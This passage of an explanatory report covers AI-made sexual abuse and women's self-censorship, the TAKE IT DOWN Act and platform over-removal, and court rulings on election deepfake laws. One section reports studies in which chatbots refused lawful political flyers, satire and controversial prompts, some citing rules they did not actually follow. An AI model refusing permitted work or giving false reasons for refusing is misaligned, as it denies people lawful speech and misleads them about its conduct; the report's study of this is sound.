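The 2020 survey is more useful for distinguishing self-censorship from withdrawal. According to the summary by the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ), 20% of the women had withdrawn from all online interaction and 38% had made themselves less visible, for instance by asking to come off air or using a pseudonym. Only 4% had quit their jobs and 2% had left journalism. The 2% figure is probably too low, because a survey of journalists will miss many people who have left the profession. Even so, far more women stayed and became less visible than left. UN Women's two briefs give no quitting rate for 2025, so the much-quoted rise concerns only self-censorship.

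### How much of it could be due to AI?

On the 2025 survey's figures, AI could explain anywhere from none to 58% of women's self-censorship on social media. Of all the women surveyed, 41% censor themselves there, and 23.8% of the 558 who answered the question on AI had experienced abuse involving it. If every woman who experienced AI abuse censors herself, and only because of AI, then AI accounts for 23.8 of the 41 percentage points, or 58%. But 59% of the women don't censor themselves, and if all those who experienced AI abuse are among them, AI explains none of the self-censorship. Deepfakes and manipulated images could explain at most 6 of the 41 points, or about 15%.

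AI's share of the self-censorship is probably somewhere in between. If, for illustration, 60% of the women who encountered AI abuse censor themselves, then about 35% of the other women must do so to give 41% overall. This 25-point gap applies to 23.8% of the women, so AI would account for about 6 of the 41 points, or a seventh of the total.

UN Women asked the same women about self-censorship and AI-made abuse, so it could replace the invented 60% with a real number, but its briefs do not break down self-censorship by exposure to AI-made abuse. Even the real number would not show that AI-made abuse caused the self-censorship, because women who attract deepfakes probably also attract more threats and insults, which might have silenced them anyway. A researcher would have to compare women who had suffered similar amounts of ordinary abuse, only some of whom had also suffered AI-made abuse.

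The results for each profession, which UN Women does publish, allow a rough check:

| Share of women who | Journalists and media workers | Activists and human rights defenders | Writers and other public communicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| censor themselves on social media | 45.3% | 42.6% | 49.6% |
| censor themselves at work | 21.7% | 20.4% | 25.6% |
| have met AI-assisted abuse | 19.4% | 28.2% | 30.3% |
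| have met deepfakes or manipulated images | 4.5% | 8.4% | 9.7% |

Activists encountered AI abuse much more often than journalists did, yet slightly fewer of them censored themselves, which is not what one would expect if AI were the main cause of self-censorship. This is weak evidence, though, because women could choose more than one profession and the small gap in self-censorship between the two groups could be due to chance.

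The true figure could also be higher than 58%. The survey question was whether AI was involved "to the best of your knowledge", and a woman who receives 500 insults can't easily tell which ones a model wrote. A woman who has never seen a fake of herself may also hold back because of what happened to a colleague. And the survey closed in mid-November 2025, about six weeks before large numbers of users began using Grok to alter women's photographs, so it doesn't cover how women responded to that.

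### Self-censorship before generative AI

Americans were censoring themselves at similar rates well before ChatGPT. *Empowering Speech by Moderating It* (Citron and Penney, 2024) cites a 2016 survey in which 41% of women and 33% of men aged 15 to 29 said they censored themselves to avoid possible online harassment, as did 24% of internet users aged 30 and over. The figure for young women matches UN Women's, although the two surveys asked different questions of different groups. The 2016 survey suggests that ordinary harassment was already enough to make many people hold back. Young men were not far behind young women, a comparison that is missing from surveys that report only on women.

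Abuse also changes how officials do their jobs. Citron and Penney report a 2019 study of women in Finnish local government in which 28% of those targeted with misogynistic hate speech were less willing to make decisions that might provoke more of it. Abuse was influencing public decisions even though these women had not left office or necessarily gone quiet.

On intimate images, the same essay cites a survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a campaign against image abuse of which Citron is vice president. It found that 26% of respondents had closed a Facebook account, 11% a Twitter account and 8% a LinkedIn account. Such withdrawal can hurt a person's career. One woman Citron interviewed gave up LinkedIn after a stranger sent her colleagues a secretly filmed video of her in a hotel shower, though she knew she would need the site to change jobs. The video was real, but a convincing fake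 might well have had the same effect.

*Online abuse pushes women out of politics* (University of Basel, 2025) describes a survey by political scientists of members of the youth wings of all the major Swiss parties. Men and women reported harassment about equally often, but women received far more sexist and sexualised comments. Women were also much more likely to say that the attacks hindered their political work or led them to withdraw. Many young women said they had become more cautious on social media, thinking longer before posting or avoiding political statements. This supports the view that the content of abuse matters more than the quantity, which would make fake nudes especially harmful. However, the survey relies on party members' own accounts of their reasons, so it can't fully support the claim in the title.

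Those reasons can be hard to separate even in a well-documented case. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher, was appointed to lead a new board at the US Department of Homeland Security. Citron and Penney recount how people circulated doctored videos of her and sent threats of rape and death while she was nine months pregnant. She resigned, closed her Twitter account and kept quiet for months. But critics had also attacked the board as a danger to free speech, which they were entitled to do, and the Biden administration shut it down, so the threats can explain her silence better than they explain the loss of her job.

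### Legislators who stayed

Politicians who say in a survey that they are thinking of quitting may still run again, so the political scientist Annie Jarman studied what politicians did in *Toll of Trolls*. She collected about 14 million tweets that mentioned 1,247 US state legislators and measured the hostility toward each legislator in the six months before the deadline for registering as a candidate. She then recorded whether each one ran for re-election, ran for another office or left, using career decisions up to 2023.

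Women received nearly twice as much hostility about their gender as men did. Yet women were less likely to leave office, doing so after about a fifth of terms, compared with nearly a quarter for men. Hostility was also less strongly associated with leaving among women than among men. Jarman's explanation is that women expect abuse before they enter politics, so those who run are already willing to put up with it.

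Jarman's main model makes the result less clear-cut. More hostility was associated with men leaving rather than running for a different office, and with women doing the opposite. The estimates for the more common choice, between leaving and standing for re-election, were too imprecise to show a difference between men and women. In a simpler model that compared leaving with any kind of campaign, women were again less likely to leave. Some women who ran for a different office may have wanted a quieter one, since Jarman found that women were more likely than men to seek lower offices as well as higher ones.

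Her definition of hostility is also broad enough to include dismissive remarks and calls to resign. One of her examples accuses a legislator of wrecking negotiations in order to complain for political reasons. Most politicians should be able to withstand such remarks. A rape threat or a fake pornographic video might affect them differently, and an average over millions of mostly milder tweets could hide the difference.

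The study undermines a claim Jarman found in more than a dozen publications, that online hostility is pushing women out of office. But it does not test whether the women who stay say less. Jarman cites a survey in which women legislators who had been targeted were more reluctant to use social media, give interviews and hold public events. A woman could stay in office for years while avoiding subjects that attract abuse.

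### People who might have run

If Jarman is right that abuse deters people from running, the effect would appear among potential candidates. Researchers have tested this by showing ordinary citizens abuse of politicians and asking about their own political plans. Because these experiments assign participants to groups at random, a difference between the groups can be attributed to what they saw.

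The results are mostly null. In Denmark, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 people to see no messages, mildly critical messages to politicians, or real insults, sexist remarks and threats. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the critical messages 7.9 for acceptability and the abusive ones 0.7. But those who saw abuse were no less willing to vote, argue online or run for office, and the researchers could rule out even a small average drop. Women did not react differently from men. On a few measures, such as signing a petition or writing to a newspaper, those who saw abuse were slightly more willing to take part, although the researchers warn against relying on that.

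Two American survey experiments with about 5,000 people in total found that watching politicians suffer abuse did not put women off campaigning any more than it did men. A comparison of municipalities found no evidence that attacks on politicians reduced the share of candidates who were women.

A British experiment, *Part of the Job?* (2024), had a different result for sexist abuse. It showed people abusive or sexist Twitter comments addressed to politicians. The abuse did not easily deter citizens in general, but there was evidence that sexist comments discouraged women. This is the result that bears most directly on nudification, a highly sexualised form of abuse, although the experiment used written comments and not fake images.

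Such experiments may also underestimate the effect of abuse. Most Danes on Facebook have already seen hateful comments about somebody, so even the group shown no messages had seen plenty before the experiment. Three more messages can't add much to years of exposure. The participants were also reading abuse of a stranger, which is very different from receiving it.

Bondeli (2024) asked 4,582 US citizens how likely politicians were to face threats, harassment and violence, and compared their answers with an estimate from research. On average they overestimated the risk, and women, queer people and non-white people overestimated it most. He then gave a randomly chosen group the lower, more accurate figures, which slightly increased their willingness to run for office.

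The effect is small, but if fear keeps people out of politics, campaigners who exaggerate the danger may keep out more of them. The people deterred are disproportionately those the campaigners want to protect. Repeating a statistic from a self-selected sample as if it described all women in public life could do this.

### What people do after they are attacked

Some of the best evidence that abuse itself reduces speech comes from studies that measure what people do instead of relying on questionnaires. *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023) covers all 57 million comments on editors' talk pages in the six most active language editions. After receiving a toxic comment, many editors contributed less for a while or stopped contributing, while others carried on as before. The paper illustrates this with 50 randomly chosen editors who had each received one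 such comment. The timing is suggestive but not conclusive, because an editor may receive a toxic comment during a quarrel that would have driven her away anyway.

The economist Rafael Jiménez Durán avoided the problem of timing with an experiment, which he describes in ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022). He reported a random selection of hateful posts to Twitter. Reporting made Twitter more likely to remove a post, and the people whom the posts had attacked then became more active. The people who wrote the posts were no less active and no less likely to post hate again.

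This is the strongest support for the idea that restricting abuse can increase speech. But it concerns a company enforcing its own rules rather than a law with penalties, and more activity on Twitter could be about any subject, not just politics.

Audiences may respond to abuse differently from its targets. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to run a field experiment on toxic content and concluded that platforms face a trade-off between curbing toxicity and increasing engagement. Removing abuse may therefore lead the people it targets to speak more while reducing engagement overall, which helps explain why companies do not remove more of it voluntarily.

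### Would a law make women more willing to speak?

If abuse silences women, a law against abuse might encourage them to speak. *When Law Frees Us to Speak* (Citron and Penney, 2019) examines this possibility using a survey that Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar and social scientist, ran in March 2015. He surveyed American internet users through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept about 1,200 of the 1,296 responses. Participants imagined that the government had passed a law with tough civil and criminal penalties for posting material online with intent to harass or intimidate somebody. They said whether the law would make them more or less likely to do various things online.

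Most people said a law against online harassment would not change their online activity or would increase it. This was true of 87% for spending time on the internet, 67% for sharing things they had made, 62% for speaking or writing about "certain topics", and 56% for contributing to social networks. Citron and Penney conclude that there was little evidence of a substantial chilling effect. But up to 38% would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics, and up to 44% would contribute less to social networks, which are large shares for a law aimed only at deliberate harassment. Penney was more guarded in the earlier *Can Cyber Harassment Laws Encourage Online Speech?*, accepting that such laws probably have "some dampening effect".

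People usually cite the finding about women. After allowing for age, income and other traits, women answered more favourably than men about spending time online, sharing and contributing to social networks. But the difference was small and not statistically significant for speaking about certain topics, the measure closest to the question. Citron and Penney suggest that the law may have helped men and women equally on that measure, or that some women took "certain topics" to include harassing ones.

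A more basic problem is that the analysis compares women with men, not women under the law with women without it. If the law made men much less willing to share and women only slightly less willing, the comparison would still favour women. The published comparison therefore can't show that the law would lead women to speak more than they do now. Respondents with privacy concerns about the law gave less favourable answers on all four measures, and on three of them this effect was larger than the effect of sex.

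The result has also been overstated. In their 2024 essay, Citron and Penney write that 87% of participants said the law would have no impact on their speaking and writing online or would make it more likely. In the original article, the figure for speaking and writing is 62%, and 87% is the figure for spending time on the internet.

The two authors have since run two more experiments with media scholar Alexis Shore, on protections for intimate privacy. In one, participants learned about legal or platform measures against privacy violations. Those who had already suffered online abuse became more willing to share intimate information, and platforms' own measures had a larger effect than legal ones. The other experiment questioned participants before and after they learned of the measures. Trust became a better predictor of intimate expression afterward, especially among women who had experienced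 abuse.

These studies are better designed than the 2015 survey, and their results point in the direction the authors expected. But they measured willingness to express intimate things, largely to partners. A woman might feel safer sending her partner a photograph and still hesitate to post about immigration.

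## Do rules on AI output suppress lawful speech?

Critics of laws against online abuse predict that these laws will make people say less. A rule on AI output could suppress lawful speech if users hold back for fear of the law, platforms take down lawful posts to be safe, or developers make their models refuse lawful requests. As with the claim about abuse, what people do is better evidence of these effects than what they expect to do.

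### Users who fear the law

Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, compared how 1,212 American internet users thought they would react to several kinds of threat. The hypothetical threats he asked them about in March 2014 included an anti-harassment law of the kind he later wrote about with Citron, government monitoring of online activity, and a legal notice about something they had posted. The notice was like those that copyright owners send under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 US law on removing infringing material.

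| Share of respondents who would be | After a personal legal notice | Under government surveillance | Under the anti-harassment law |
|---|---|---|---|
| less likely to speak or write about certain topics online | 75% | 62% | 39% |
| more careful about what they say online | 81% | 78% | 69% |
| less likely to share things they made themselves | 72% | 60% | 34% |

A letter addressed to them personally deterred far more people than a law that applied to everyone. Even a friend's post about receiving such a letter would make 76% of people more careful.

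Penney then asked what people would do if the notice they received was mistaken. 34% said they would challenge it, 36% said they would not, and 30% didn't know. Most people in the last two groups mentioned the cost. Of all respondents, 70% said they were unlikely to repost the material. The notice deterred women more than men, and women were slightly less likely to challenge it. A law meant to protect women from abuse could therefore hurt them if it made false legal threats easier to send.

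The study shares the weaknesses of the surveys on abuse, including its reliance on volunteers. Its respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, whereas UN Women's respondents reported what they had already done. Some of the caution may be what the law intends, such as a man deciding not to threaten a stranger online. The 39% and the 38% in Citron and Penney's later article on harassment laws probably come from the same respondents. The two articles give different years for the survey, but their samples and results are very similar.

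Later researchers have used stronger methods, but to study surveillance rather than rules about speech. Festic, Buchi and colleagues randomly exposed 827 people to accounts of how companies and governments collect data about them, at 19 points over six weeks. Individuals felt less comfortable giving opinions online after reading them, but people who saw more of the accounts overall were not reliably less comfortable than people who saw fewer. The experiment measured comfort rather than actual posting.

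Penney does not think his results are a reason to reject laws against online abuse. In *How Online Harms Regulation Empower Speech and Engagement*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy on Canada's planned legislation, he calls chilling effects real but says the evidence that regulation causes them is "far less clear". People also have several reasons to keep quiet at once. *Fear of Speaking Out Online* (Calvert, 2025) lists legal sanctions, job loss, ostracism and violence. Researchers who ask people only about the law will tend to attribute all their caution to it.

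None of these studies tested a law on AI output, so the evidence that such laws silence ordinary users is weaker than the evidence that abuse silences them. American courts will still hear the claim about these laws, because people can bring a First Amendment challenge by alleging that a law deters speech, as *Chill* (2026) explains.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act forbids

The second worry, that platforms remove too much, is now mainly about one US federal statute, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The act punishes people who publish non-consensual intimate imagery, whether real or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove it on request.

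The criminal part calls an AI-made image a "digital forgery" if it is an intimate picture of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. Anyone who knowingly publishes such a forgery of an adult online commits a crime if four conditions hold:

- The person depicted did not consent to its publication.
- She had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
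- What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the person depicted is a minor, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody sexually. Threatening to publish a forgery in order to intimidate or extort is also a crime. The exceptions include good-faith disclosures to the police and legitimate medical, scientific or educational purposes.

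The TAKE IT DOWN Act creates a narrow crime. A cartoon is not a forgery under the Act because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. Bikini and lingerie pictures fall outside the definition of intimate imagery, so many of the images that Grok users made in January 2026 would not count. The Act punishes only publishing, so a man who generates a fake nude and keeps it to himself does not break the law. The Act also excludes images that are a matter of public concern. This should help it in court, since speech on such matters generally gets more First Amendment protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

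The wording of the Take It Down Act may protect some people too little. Techdirt's *A Takedown Of The Take It Down Act* points out that "what is depicted" could mean the body parts or sexual acts shown rather than the particular image. On that reading, a woman who has worked in pornography would have no protection against a fake of herself. Greeno (2025), in *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?*, calls the Act a "monumental step" but considers its language ambiguous and its exceptions too few.

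### Forty-eight hours

The removal part applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate imagery. It leaves out email and internet providers. Since 19 May 2026, each of these platforms has needed a process that works as follows:

1. The person depicted, or somebody she has authorised, sends a written notice. It must contain a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual.
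2. Once the platform receives a valid request, it must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours at most.
3. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove any identical copies it knows of.

A platform that fails to "reasonably comply" faces enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to FTC (2026) guidance for businesses. If a platform removes an image in good faith because circumstances made it appear unlawful, it can't be held liable for the removal, even if the image was lawful.

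The limits on the crime in the Take It Down Act do not apply to the Act's requirement that platforms remove images. Suppose a satirist posts a realistic AI picture of a naked senator to mock his vanity. The picture comments on a public figure, so the satirist might escape prosecution because the crime does not cover matters of public concern. But the removal duty covers any intimate image of an identifiable person posted without that person's consent, so the senator could have the picture taken down. Some lawful speech could therefore be removed even if platforms judged every notice correctly.

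Critics worry more about false notices. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies AI-made child abuse imagery, objects that the Act gives users no right to appeal a removal and sets no penalty for notices sent in bad faith. The DMCA, by contrast, lets users formally contest a removal and makes people who knowingly send false notices liable for damages. Pfefferkorn expects platforms to "remove first, ask questions never" and thinks sex workers and queer and trans people will be hurt most. The EFF warns that powerful people will use the Act to remove lawful speech they dislike, and President Trump has vowed to use it against unflattering speech about himself.

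An appeal would be worth having, but Penney's results suggest it would save only a minority of posts, since a third of his respondents said they would contest a mistaken notice. A penalty for lying in a notice might do more, because it would deter false notices before anyone had to answer them.

The argument for the Act is that, without it, victims can struggle to get images removed. Jess Asato says it took a lawyer's letter to make X act. Most people depicted in such images have no lawyer, and hearing the poster's side first would leave the picture up while the two sides argued. Pfefferkorn accepts much of this. She knows from her research that victims fear the images will come up whenever somebody searches for their names, and she thinks a working removal process could ease that fear. Some platforms joined a voluntary removal scheme in 2021, so for them the law partly makes an existing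 practice compulsory.

The subject matter also limits the abuse. A moderator can easily see whether a post contains a nude or sexual picture, and a politician's notice about a critical article without one is invalid. But platforms that handle notices automatically might not check, and the duty to remove identical copies encourages automation because employees can't search a whole network by eye. Pfefferkorn doubts that this duty is constitutional. Congress deliberately didn't require platforms to search for child sexual abuse material, for First and Fourth Amendment reasons that may apply here too.

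### One doubtful notice

For example, a photographer posts a nude portrait that the model agreed to publish. Someone claiming to be the model's agent sends the platform a notice saying that she did not agree. The moderator thinks there is a 10% chance that the notice is genuine.

If the platform leaves the picture up and the notice was genuine, the civil penalty for one violation is at most $53,088. Most mistakes will never reach a court, so suppose that the FTC pursues one in a hundred to the full amount. With a 10% chance that the notice is genuine, the expected penalty is 10% of 1% of $53,088, or about $53. If the platform removes the picture, it loses a few cents of advertising and may have to answer an angry message, at a total cost of perhaps $1. Leaving the picture up therefore has an expected cost about 50 times that of removing it.

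Checking who is right does not help the platform much either. If a phone call and half an hour of staff time cost $30, and the notice turns out to be false, the platform has spent $30 to avoid losing $1. The photographer may have lost a client or an exhibition, but the platform does not bear that loss. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises companies on the Act, similarly says the incentives favour a "somewhat aggressive approach".

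The result depends heavily on the chance of enforcement, which I set at one in a hundred only for illustration. At one in ten thousand, the expected penalty falls to 53 cents, and leaving the picture up becomes cheaper than removing it. The two choices cost the same at about one in 5,300. The words "reasonably comply" should also lower the risk for a platform that records why it refused a notice, though keeping those records costs money too. The good-faith shield probably changes less than critics suggest, because American users already rarely had a claim against a platform for deleting their posts.

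### The record since May 2026

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May and opened a website for complaints. The week before, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to about a dozen large companies to remind them of their obligations. The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, saying that they appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. The letter states that it is not a formal finding that the company broke the law. In late September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still encouraged people to report platforms that had ignored a request for 48 hours.

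Even a complete count of these complaints would be a poor measure of over-removal, because the website only takes complaints about platforms that failed to remove an image or had no process for requesting removal. A photographer whose lawful portrait was taken down could not report the removal there.

The Take It Down Act has led to a criminal conviction in a case that raises no close free speech question. James Strahler of Ohio was sentenced to 15 years in September 2026. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars for 15 Years* (Cole, 2026) reports that he sent women threats of sexual assault and AI-made pictures of one of them having sex with male relatives. He also posted AI images of boys from his community in sex acts with their mothers and grandmothers. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. The first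 two crimes probably account for most of the sentence, since the Act's maximum penalties are low.

In June the Justice Department seized whole websites that had published deepfake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Seizing a site, unlike removing a picture, also takes down anything lawful on it, so how much this matters depends on how much lawful material the sites held.

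Pfefferkorn called the Act "a recipe for rampant abuse" on the day the platforms' duties began, so she was predicting abuse from incentives like those in the photographer's case. She asked platforms to publish how many notices they receive, how many they reject, how quickly they act and how many posts they later restore, and she thought the end of 2026 was a reasonable deadline. The Act does not require platforms to publish these figures, and without them outsiders can't work out what share of the removed images was lawful.

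There is therefore less evidence so far that the Act causes over-removal than that abuse causes self-censorship. The mechanism for over-removal is plausible and fairly easy to calculate, but no survey or audit yet shows how often it happens. If platforms publish their numbers, the share of notices they reject will be especially informative, because a platform that rejects almost none is either receiving unusually few false notices or not reading them.

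### Models that refuse

A chatbot's refusal leaves even less trace than a deleted post, because the speech is never produced. Researchers can still measure refusals by sending models the same requests and counting how many each one refuses.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked each model to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The models refused 34% of the requests about the first group and 14% of those about the second.

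Some refusals cited foreign law. One model declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing the country's law against insulting the monarch. But the Board sent its requests from Australia, to servers mostly in the United States, and neither country forbids mocking the Thai king. The reasons models give for refusing are also unreliable. Several refusals stated that the model never produced material against named leaders, but those models then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

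The Board could not determine the cause, but its results make some explanations less likely. Two of the ten models refused none of these requests, whatever the country, so the law can't have forced the others to refuse. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate although it protects criticism of its government, so a place's own speech laws do not explain the whole pattern. Sensitivity about China may better explain Taiwan's rate. Models may also be cautious about helping someone protest where protesters go to prison, which would fit their refusing flyers more often than limericks.

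When foreign censorship affects chatbots in other countries, it may do so through their training data. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* describes a separate study in which scholars at American universities found that US-built models are vulnerable to foreign control when they learn from non-English text that governments have influenced. In that case, a foreign law on what people may publish, rather than a rule on AI output, suppresses speech in a chatbot in Ohio or Sydney.

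The Board's results are limited as evidence about ordinary users because it tested the underlying models, with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, rather than the chatbots people use. It also counted evasive answers as refusals, including limericks that contained no criticism. The difference between the two groups of countries came from two kinds of request. When the Board asked for opinions instead, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups, and the rate depended mainly on the model. The Board thinks this reflects developers' choices. Anthropic, for example, says it trains its models to be politically even-handed.

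Refusals of controversial but lawful requests seem to have become less common. In 2024 The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, put 268 prompts to six chatbots on subjects such as transgender athletes and the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts, against about 25% when the researchers repeated the tests in 2025, according to results that FIRE published. The think tank blamed the companies' own rules. In its report *That Violates My Policies* (2025), it recalls that the 2024 assessment found these rules so broad and vague that they often restricted speech unduly.

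Legislatures were adding rules on AI during the same period, so if law were the main cause of refusals, one would expect refusals to rise. This is only suggestive, because refusals might have fallen further without the new rules, and officials who complained about biased chatbots may have pushed companies to refuse fewer requests. Law and company policy are also not separate explanations when a company adopts a cautious policy because it fears a lawsuit.

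These measurements cover political and social controversy, while deepfake laws mostly concern sexual content. A developer that wants to prevent fake nudes of real women might also block erotic fiction, sex education or nude figure drawing, and the political tests can't detect that. A clearer test would compare how one model responds to users in a state with a specific ban and to users elsewhere. Grok's changes in Minnesota make that comparison possible.

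## Speech challenges to election deepfake laws and Colorado's AI law

American courts protect political speech more strongly than any other kind, so a state ban on political deepfakes is harder to defend in court than a ban on fake nudes. More than half the states have passed such bans anyway, according to a count by Public Citizen, a consumer group, cited in The Washington Times (2026). Federal judges have since ruled against the laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. Minnesota's law has survived challenges so far because no judge has ruled on whether it is constitutional.

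### The Harris video

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator who calls himself Mr Reagan online, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. An AI imitation of her voice said, "I was selected because I am the ultimate diversity hire." Kohls put "PARODY" in the title, and a notice on YouTube disclosed the digital editing. Elon Musk then shared the video on X without saying it was a parody.

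California's governor, Gavin Newsom, found Musk's post misleading and signed a bill to outlaw it, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. That September, California passed AB 2655, which put duties on platforms, and AB 2839, which allowed lawsuits against people who distribute deepfakes. Kohls sued the day Newsom signed AB 2655. In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez ruled against both laws, for different reasons.

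### AB 2655 and Section 230

AB 2655 gave social media companies 72 hours to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) explains. X Corp. and the video site Rumble argued that this conflicted with Section 230 because their users had made the posts. Judge Mendez agreed, and Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* quotes him as saying that the platforms had nothing to do with the videos.

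The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California did not decide the companies' First Amendment claims in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025). California then agreed, in the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), not to enforce the law against any service that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

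The ruling therefore leaves open whether requiring companies to remove political deepfakes is censorship. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, but Congress can impose duties that a state can't, such as the 48-hour removal rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If Congress copied AB 2655, the companies would have to rely on the First Amendment to challenge it.

### AB 2839 and the First Amendment

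AB 2839 covered fake audio or video that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, if it was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes about election officials and voting machines that might undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only reposted it.

In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated by content, speaker and viewpoint. It banned fakes that made a candidate look bad but allowed those that made a candidate look good. California compared the banned fakes to defamation and fraud. Mendez replied that fraud requires somebody to have relied on the lie and that only the person harmed can sue for defamation, while AB 2839 let almost anyone sue over harm that might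 never happen.

The law therefore faced strict scrutiny. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, citing among other examples a robocall before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told people not to vote. But he held that the state had less restrictive options. It could rely on existing defamation, privacy and copyright law, or pay for public education. It could also confine the ban to lies about when, where or how to vote, or allow only candidates who were actually harmed to sue.

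California's expert testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert cited Grok and Community Notes, the crowdsourced corrections on X, as fact-checking that already works at scale. Judge Mendez held that the state had not shown such measures would fail. This is the weakest part of his reasoning, because neither tool can correct a robocall. Libel law is also too slow to help during an election. Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI in 2025, about two years after the false statement.

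Mendez also found the law unconstitutionally vague under the Fourteenth Amendment. He gave the example of a satirical video of a candidate calling for open borders, which would please some of her voters and offend others, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her prospects. When he asked California's lawyer whether the Harris video broke the law, the lawyer took no position.

His injunction protects only the plaintiffs. Anyone else who faces a claim under AB 2839 would have to make the same arguments.

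### Labels on jokes

AB 2839 exempted satire that carried a disclaimer, but the required type was so large that the disclaimer would often have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that such a rule "would kill the joke". California suggested dropping the size requirement. Mendez refused because satirists would still have to label their work, while people who meant to deceive would not.

Hawaii's Act 191, a similar 2024 law, prohibited recklessly distributing deceptive media about candidates. It applied from February of every election year until the November general election. A video was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest text, and its creator cited the original footage. Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down in January 2026. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) calls her ruling an important victory for "satiric commentary".

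One of the plaintiffs, Dawn O'Brien, has about 7,500 Facebook followers. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), she wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". She said she would post nothing rather than add a disclaimer or risk prosecution. As a plaintiff she had a reason to say this, but unlike the surveys of chilling effects, her statement is direct testimony that a law on AI output was silencing a particular speaker.

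O'Brien also wanted to post an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing Green, which some voters might have believed. Another plaintiff, the satirical site The Babylon Bee, told the court that people had mistaken its jokes for real news. The plaintiffs used such mistakes to show that the law applied to satire, but the mistakes also show that satire can mislead.

The Harris video shows why labels are difficult. Kohls put his label in the title, and it disappeared when Musk shared the video. A label across the whole picture would have stayed on the video when it was reposted, but it would have covered what people wanted to watch. A small mark inside the picture might be a reasonable compromise, though Mendez would apply strict scrutiny to any compulsory label on this kind of speech.

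### Officials and their critics

Another objection is that politicians will use these laws against people who mock them. Newsom's reaction to the Harris video is one reason to worry. Another comes from Montana, where a 2025 law bars AI content meant to deceive voters in the 60 days before an election. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) reports that Dan Bartel, a former state senator, sent out mailers that showed three candidates holding pride flags and wearing buttons with their preferred pronouns.

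Montana's election regulator had received three complaints about the mailers. The day before a federal court hearing in August 2026, the regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and said all three complaints would be dismissed, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Bartel. In September, Judge Susan Watters ruled for Bartel's committee on First Amendment grounds, Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

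A committee without lawyers might have stopped sending mailers as soon as the complaints arrived. But a candidate could plausibly hold a pride flag, so some voters may have mistaken the pictures for photographs. The three candidates had a fair grievance even if the law was a bad way to address it.

### Minnesota's statute

Minnesota's law, section 609.771, is narrower. It defines a deepfake as material so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows something the person really said or did. Sharing one is a crime if:

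- the person sharing it knows it is a deepfake or recklessly disregards the possibility;
- the person depicted has not consented;
- the aim is to injure a candidate or influence an election;
- it happens in a set period before an election or a party's nominating convention.

The maximum penalty is 90 days in prison and a $1,000 fine, or five years and $10,000 in aggravated cases. Since 2024 a convicted candidate also loses the nomination or office. The law doesn't mention parody.

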